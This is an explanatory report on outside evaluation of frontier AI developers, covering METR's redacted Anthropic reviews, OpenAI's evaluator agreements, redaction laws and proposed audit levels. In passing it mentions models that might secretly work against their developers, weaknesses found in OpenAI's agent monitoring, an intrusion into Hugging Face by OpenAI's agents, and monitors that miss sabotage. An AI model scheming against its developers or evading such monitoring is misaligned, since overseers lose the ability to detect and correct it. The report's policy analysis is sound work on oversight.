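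Outsiders still learned a good deal from the published part. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. METR's report includes scores for unreleased models, which make that argument hard to defend. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

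Anthropic also limited what METR could examine. The original plan included a check of how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. As a result, nobody outside Anthropic learned the answer, whereas an evaluator whose report is redacted still knows what was removed. Readers know the check was planned only because METR reported it.

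### The public and private risk reports

The same day, METR published a companion review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had given METR a private version, written for the company itself and its reviewer, so METR could compare it with the public one.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

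Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but implied too much certainty. A reader would take "not yet" to mean that the company was confident it was below the line, when it privately thought it might be above it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. Replacing "not yet by a factor of 2" with "about a factor of 2" would hardly have helped a competitor, so the concern about accelerating other developers does little to justify the wording.

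METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact the review, yet METR still published this second conclusion, which was awkward for the company. Its publication is better evidence than the company's own assurance that Anthropic has no veto.

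### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed its agreements on November 16, 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the access covers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use." These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Each evaluator gets the access that it and OpenAI agree its project needs.

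Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behavior, that models do not show it under demanding tests, that they have not attempted it when used inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, its limitations, and any questions it could not assess.

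METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. The second would test OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, but the two sides have only a preliminary agreement on it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had already spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in that monitoring and found several. *Bot Mutiny* reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones affecting its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

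Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they run, will analyze OpenAI's models during training and help fix problems. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire may do useful work under these terms, but it is a weak example of independent evaluation because it reports mainly to the company it examines.

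Transluce is a nonprofit research organization that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed a public letter in September asking for stricter terms than companies usually offer.

Apollo has described its publication terms in the most detail. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge those conclusions.

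Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week during training. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that and explain how the refusal limited the assessment, but it could not repeat what the engineer said.

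The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may misremember or know only some of the facts, and a published mistake would harm both organizations. It works badly for facts that leave no record, such as a manager's spoken instruction to ignore a warning. Asking for an attestation also tells OpenAI what someone has disclosed, and in a small team the company might easily guess who disclosed it. Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI a reason to cooperate, but the public may learn only that the company would not confirm something.

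Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the evaluators well chosen. But he argues that OpenAI has not kept the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on September 12 to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge is weaker than Altman's promise, so the agreements could fulfill it even if Mowshowitz is right. According to Mowshowitz, some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

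### Employees who talk to outsiders

Interviews are useful to an evaluator only if employees feel able to speak. OpenAI's record on this is mixed.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company or mention that they had made this promise. People who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said he had not known about the threat to equity. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise not to criticize it.

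Before that change, a former employee who confirmed a true but damaging fact to an outside evaluator could have been in breach, even if the fact was already public. Because the agreements were secret, evaluators also couldn't tell whether a former employee's silence meant anything. No public evidence shows that the terms stopped a particular evaluation, but such evidence was unlikely to emerge because the people bound by the terms could not discuss them.

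The second case involves METR directly. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied dismissing the researchers for their safety concerns or public statements. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job.

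These accounts are at least partly compatible, since an employee whose job includes talking to METR could still tell it something the company had not agreed to share. An outsider would need to see the rules, the messages and any permission the researchers had to judge the dismissals, and none of these is public. The case therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI punished anyone for helping an evaluator.

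The dismissals could still make the remaining staff more cautious. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Five weeks later, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo talk to its employees. An engineer who remembers the dismissals may well say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this problem with little effort by publishing the rules for such conversations and promising not to punish employees who follow them.

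### What METR's own staff may not say

Evaluators also restrict information among their own employees. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, which cover access to unreleased models, relationships with companies, funding and policy work. At the strictest level, only the researchers on a project know which company's model they are testing. Everyone uses an animal codename for the model, such as "playful-panda," even in conversations where both people know what it means.

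Besides keeping documents private, METR staff must base any comment on AI companies on public evidence alone. They may point out, for example, that a company's published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to being able to do a certain task. METR warns them not to confirm that they *don't* have access to something, because a series of denials would reveal what they do have. It also warns them not to bet on public prediction markets about topics on which they may have inside knowledge. New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

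If a METR researcher sees at one company that a safeguard fails far more often than the public believes, the researcher can't hint at this to a journalist, a legislator or a colleague on another project. The public can learn of the finding only through an official report, after the company has made any redactions it has the right to make. If the company removes the failure rate, the researcher still can't disclose it afterward.

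METR could hardly work without rules like these, because it may hold secrets from several competing companies at once. Its security is also a concern. METR's *Updates* reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But the policy makes the redaction terms more important, because METR's staff cannot informally correct a misleading public impression.

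### How much evidence outsiders need

On September 18, 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their arrangements, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Kokotajlo. They ask companies to accept at least these conditions:

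- Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them and never makes payment depend on what they find.
- Several organizations with different expertise take part, and may report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
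- The company may not retaliate over unflattering results, and funding continues even if it dislikes them.
- Access matches that of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories would allow a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. They want companies to adopt terms of this kind as standards, and give the example of AEF-1, a set of standard terms for outside evaluations. The letter links to early uses of AEF-1 by Transluce, by SecureBio (a nonprofit that works on biological threats), and by METR in its Frontier Risk Report.

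Anthropic could argue that its November redactions meet the letter's test, since preventing other developers from speeding up arguably concerns both intellectual property and public safety. The test is therefore less strict than it first appears. It depends mostly on what counts as "critical", and the letter doesn't specify who decides that. Anthropic makes that decision under its current agreement.

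In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the evidence matters more than an evaluator's verdict. She points out that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so an auditor who certifies a company is offering an opinion on an open scientific question. She would rather evaluators act like scientists and publish enough for others to reach their own conclusions.

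Cotra expects three benefits from evaluators publishing their work. Companies would learn from each other's safety work, which, for legal and competitive reasons, they rarely share privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could help write safety standards. The public could also judge whether an evaluator was careless or too friendly to the companies, because its reasoning would be published. She accepts that no evaluator can publish everything. For example, METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

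The first of these benefits conflicts with Anthropic's reason for its redactions, because Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence and Anthropic wants to prevent that. The seriousness of the conflict depends on the subject. If METR finds that a certain way of monitoring AI agents misses most sabotage, publishing the result helps every company become safer and makes none of their models more capable. Publishing evidence about the speed of research, however, can help a competitor accelerate. Evidence transparency is therefore easiest to defend for safeguards and hardest for the question METR studied at Anthropic. A company that redacted a report on its safeguards as heavily would need a better reason, such as the risk that attackers would exploit an unrepaired weakness.

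Access alone proves little, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states in its title. A team can spend months in a company's offices and still use poor methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a related argument in October, EconoTimes reports. She said that evaluators need expertise in the particular system and that results are hard to compare if everyone tests differently. Reproducing a test may require the model's weights. The software around a model also matters, because good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. These problems would remain even if companies gave up all their redaction rights, but publishing the methods and evidence would let other experts notice them.

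Anthropic says a qualified outsider can see what the public can't and report "evidence and reasoned conclusions." It compares embedded evaluators to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair in that both see far more than they publish. But METR can evaluate only by invitation and lacks the power of an examiner's government agency to demand records and order changes.

### Doubts about METR's independence

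In the NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) describes widespread questions about the science of evaluation and the field's independence. METR itself disclosed some reasons for doubt. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

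Money seems to be a smaller problem than access. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not rely on fees from the companies it evaluates, though it does accept free use of their models. With that much funding, losing free use would probably harm its work less than losing internal access, since only Anthropic can give evaluators internal access to Anthropic.

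METR's published work offers some reassurance. It has called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and concluded that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold without saying so. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were confirming their own view. None of this rules out subtler influence, such as gentler wording or a decision not to contest a redaction, which only someone who had seen the unredacted report could check for.

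Besides METR and SecureBio, Anthropic has chosen the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture also has a large partnership with Anthropic to sell services based on Anthropic's models, which appears to conflict with the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

One remedy is to let another party review the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz, who wanted fewer redactions but thinks the report was worthwhile despite them, suggests that Congress ask for the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would not require publication, so lawmakers could check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions without revealing it to competitors. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

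## Laws that would require access to frontier models

METR and Apollo work inside AI companies only by invitation. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that bind the developers of frontier models. Only the EU law expressly lets a public authority examine a model. Illinois will require companies to hire an outside auditor from 2028. California and New York require documents and reports but no inspection.

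| Law | Who may inspect | What they may see | Who decides what is a trade secret | What is published | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Nobody | The state gets incident reports and the company's own summaries of risks from internal use | The company, unless the state sues | A safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
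| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody, unless new rules provide for it | Much the same as in California | The company, unless the state sues | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | An auditor the company hires | The auditor sees unredacted documents; the state gets a redacted audit report | The company, unless the state sues | The same, plus a summary of the audit and the redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
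| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents, the model and its source code | The company in what it publishes; the Commission and the courts in a dispute over access | Summaries, without commercial secrets | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws share most of their definitions. Their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws address "catastrophic risk," meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. They don't cover a sepsis model that misses most cases or a biased credit score, however many people it harms.

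### The redaction clauses

California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI legislation archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

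A company may redact whatever is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. No official reviews the redactions. The attorney general could sue, arguing that an unnecessary redaction made the published document incomplete, but would first have to suspect this without seeing the missing text.

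New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act's redaction clause, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has almost the same wording as California's. Earlier drafts required an outside audit, but the final version dropped it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can still add requirements. The Act mentions requiring companies to send the office their frameworks, but doesn't specify whether the office could demand unredacted copies.

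Under all three laws, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so it doesn't trigger the duty to publish a report. This removes one possible reason for refusing early access.

California and Illinois also void some confidentiality terms in employees' contracts. A developer can't use a contract to stop staff who manage the risk of serious safety incidents from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. Neither law lists outside evaluators as protected recipients, so neither would protect an engineer who reported the same danger to METR.

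### What the Illinois auditor can report

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor must have access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises, forbid copies and restrict note-taking.

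The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's signed report must describe the methods, any conflicts of interest, the company's internal controls and any important departures from the law. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and the report, "with appropriate redactions."

If state officials ask for access to the auditor's report, the company may make the same redactions that the Act allows in public documents. Suppose the auditor finds that a company skipped a safety test its framework had promised. If the company regards the test's design as a trade secret, it might redact most of the description. The attorney general would then know that something had gone wrong but might not be able to tell how serious it was, even though the size of the fine depends on severity.

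The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. But the audit provisions don't entitle officials to any. A developer might provide one voluntarily, or officials might get one through a lawsuit.

The audit is also narrower than an evaluation of the model. It checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and reports, including the requirement that it follow its own framework. The Act doesn't mention letting the auditor test a model. A company whose framework is undemanding could follow it and pass the audit.

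### How trade secrets could empty these laws

Legal scholar Julius Hattingh predicted much of this problem in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), while the bills were still drafts. He accepts that AI companies have valuable secrets and that the law should protect them, but worries that the broad definition of a trade secret can cover a testing method, a failed experiment or the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability.

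A company could therefore obey the law and still publish a framework from which readers learn very little. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents an efficient safety test, which competitors could copy if they knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, so outsiders could not judge whether the test was any good. Other companies might redact embarrassing information even when their claim to secrecy is weak, because nobody would check it.

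The New York and Illinois bills he examined would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted framework. The laws those states enacted contain no such right, so his criticism applies to them more strongly. He also doubted that auditors would solve the problem, since a private auditor chosen by the company may have little interest or expertise in contesting trade secret claims.

Hattingh proposes two changes. The first is a public interest exception, under which a company could not redact information as a trade secret if the public needed it to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. The company could still redact the information for another reason, such as public safety, and lawmakers could exempt model weights from the exception.

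The second is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The company sends the attorney general its redactions and the reasons for them.
2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the company can defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The company publishes the revised document.

Similar procedures exist for hazardous chemicals and, in several states, for fracking fluids. Hattingh considers the exception more important because it would set expectations early about how the government will treat AI companies' trade secrets. But the procedure would be easier to adopt, since it lets an official read the secret without necessarily making it public. It would also expose weak claims, while the exception would let the company judge them itself.

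Neither change would stop a company from leaving sensitive material out of its framework. Hattingh accepts that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include. Anthropic's February report on automated research, for example, had no redactions because the company had never included the underlying evidence. Lawmakers would have to specify the required contents as well as limit the redactions.

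He also warns against waiting. American courts treat trade secrets as property, so the government may have to compensate a company if a law forces it to publish one. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) turned largely on what the company could reasonably have expected. The Supreme Court protected pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but not data it submitted after the law had changed to allow disclosure. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law on publishing cigarette ingredients, partly because tobacco companies had traditionally been allowed to keep them secret. If AI companies' redactions go unquestioned for some years, the companies could make the same argument. *Monsanto* suggests that a clear new statute could still change expectations for information submitted later, so delay would make reform harder but probably not impossible.

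### The Commission's powers and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can conduct its own evaluation of the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It may request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

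The Commission can fine a company that denies access up to 3 percent of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times the highest fine for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, including source code, so the experts can't freely publish what they find. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary. An outside researcher gets no right of access from these powers unless the Commission appoints them.

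The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Meta declined to sign it that month. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. Signatories also give the Commission their full safety documents and, when needed to manage the risks, publish summaries with sensitive commercial information removed.

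For testing after release, the Code also requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access and bars them from retaliating against evaluators who follow the rules. A company can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days. This is a much stronger protection than anything in the state laws, and it rules out the kind of open-ended approval right OpenAI had over METR's GPT-5 report.

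The Code is less clear about how much evaluators get to see. It calls for "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues explain may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Access was uneven before the Commission's powers began. For example, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

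### Telling a regulator and telling the public

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that the AI Act doesn't distinguish clearly enough between giving information to a regulator and publishing it. Publication can let competitors copy a system, whereas a regulator can examine the same material under a duty of confidentiality. A reason not to publish information is therefore often a poor reason to withhold it from a regulator. Gauci fears that companies will still use trade secret claims to delay inspections, because authorities must show that a request is strictly necessary, while a company can simply assert that something is confidential.

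He would reverse this burden. Companies would have 30 days to show that disclosure would cause a specific and proportionate harm. If they didn't, regulators would automatically get the material in a secure setting. He also proposes an industry levy to fund secure facilities where technical experts could examine algorithms. He relies partly on the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, which didn't let the company decide what stays secret. That ruling interpreted data protection law, so it supports his argument by analogy but doesn't settle disputes under the AI Act.

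His criticism is too broad when applied to frontier models. The Commission has the right to request source code, and the Code provides for separate full and public versions of safety documents, so the distinction he wants already exists. The criticism fits Illinois much better, where the law gives even state officials the redacted report written for the public.

### The companies' concerns

Besides the risk that a leak would help attackers, Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. An NDA does little to prevent this, because a person can't forget how a competitor solved a problem. Preparing secure access also takes time from the staff who know the systems best.

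Mandatory audits would make the last two problems worse, because every large developer would need an audit and few people are qualified to do one. Companies could reduce the risk by giving different parts of an audit to different people, appointing one employee to coordinate requests, and using standard terms instead of negotiating each visit. None of this would remove the risk, but financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers already see valuable secrets under similar controls.

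The concern about competition is strongest when a law requires publication and weaker when a regulator reads a document on the company's premises. Security can be a good reason to refuse publication or regulatory access, for example if an official wants to take away a copy of the weights. The remedy is usually to let the official examine the weights where they are stored.

### Four levels of assurance

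Auditors also need to tell readers how far to trust a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because a company whose public model is safe may use a more dangerous one internally.

| Level | Access and duration | What the audit could detect | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
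|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of a system and limited internal information, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Some of the model's internal data, company records and interviews, for months | Careless practices and selective reporting of good results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
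| AAL-3 | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision, for years | Most concealment and undisclosed major training runs | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including of hardware, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

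The cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the two highest levels infeasible in January 2026 but hoped research could make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

The Illinois audit doesn't fully match any of these levels. Its auditor gets unredacted documents, as at AAL-2, but may never query a model, which even AAL-1 requires. The fines also look small compared with the cost of an audit. An AAL-2 audit could cost as much as the maximum fine for a first failure to hold one, though later fines can be three times higher.

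### Paying auditors and checking their work

Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on an audit's results, but they recognize that an auditor may still soften a report to be hired again or keep its access. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 toward ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they examine. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor.

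Lead auditors could not hold shares in the company, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before working on related audits. Auditing firms would avoid relying heavily on one client. In finance, the usual warning level is 10 to 15 percent of a firm's fees coming from one client, but this might be too strict for AI because there are few frontier companies. An oversight body modeled on the one that inspects American financial auditors would set standards, check audits and remove accreditation from poor auditors. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

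The proposal's many contributors include staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo and Transluce, organizations that assess AI companies or promote auditing. These contributors know the work well, but their organizations would benefit from more demand for it. The plan to inspect auditors and publish their conflicts of interest is therefore an important safeguard against self-interest among the proposal's own supporters.

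### Whether the public learns more at a higher level

Each audit report would state its scope, level, conclusions and reasoning, along with anything the company refused to show. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. The public would get a summary or a redacted version.

A favorable conclusion from a higher-level audit means more. Suppose that 20 of 100 audited companies have a serious hidden problem, and auditors never report a problem that doesn't exist. If a basic audit finds eight of the 20, then 92 companies pass, and 12 of them (13 percent) have the problem. If a deeper audit finds 18, then 82 companies pass, and only two of them (about 2 percent) have it. Readers therefore have more reason to trust a favorable conclusion from the deeper audit, even if its published report is no longer than the basic audit's.

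Deeper access doesn't make an auditor's conclusion easier for outsiders to check, and may make it harder. After an AAL-1 audit of a public model, other researchers could repeat some of the queries. An AAL-3 auditor might report that the company had carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, but nobody outside could verify this without the company's computing records, which it would probably redact. METR's November report on Anthropic had the same weakness, because readers couldn't see most of the evidence that METR's unusually deep access produced.

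The extra assurance therefore depends on knowing how often auditors miss problems. Without that information, the public mainly learns from a higher assurance level that someone else has seen more. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audits as well. If it published how often it found serious mistakes, readers could judge the auditors without seeing any company's secrets.

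### Pending federal bills

Congress has not passed a law requiring access to frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three main proposals as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Status on December 4, 2026 | Main approach |
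|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Discussion draft, not yet a formal bill | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Schiff | Introduced in the Senate, not passed | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Trahan | Announced in revised form, not passed | Sets up evaluations but is the least prescriptive of the three |

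The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline of the bill on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Under the bill, government evaluators would no longer need a company's invitation to evaluate its frontier models. Disclosure rules would determine whether the public learned what they found, as they do for bank examiners' findings.

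The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. A later administration could drop this deadline more easily than one set by statute.

Companies and campaigners are trying to influence the final terms. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition letter, ARI (2026), urging the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent because companies decide how much they disclose under voluntary transparency. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

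Federal legislation could also weaken state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state laws for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that, in return, leading developers would have faced audits twice a year. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. But Illinois will let a company follow a federal law instead of the state's if Illinois finds the federal audit and reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent. Congress's redaction rules could therefore govern Illinois audits too.
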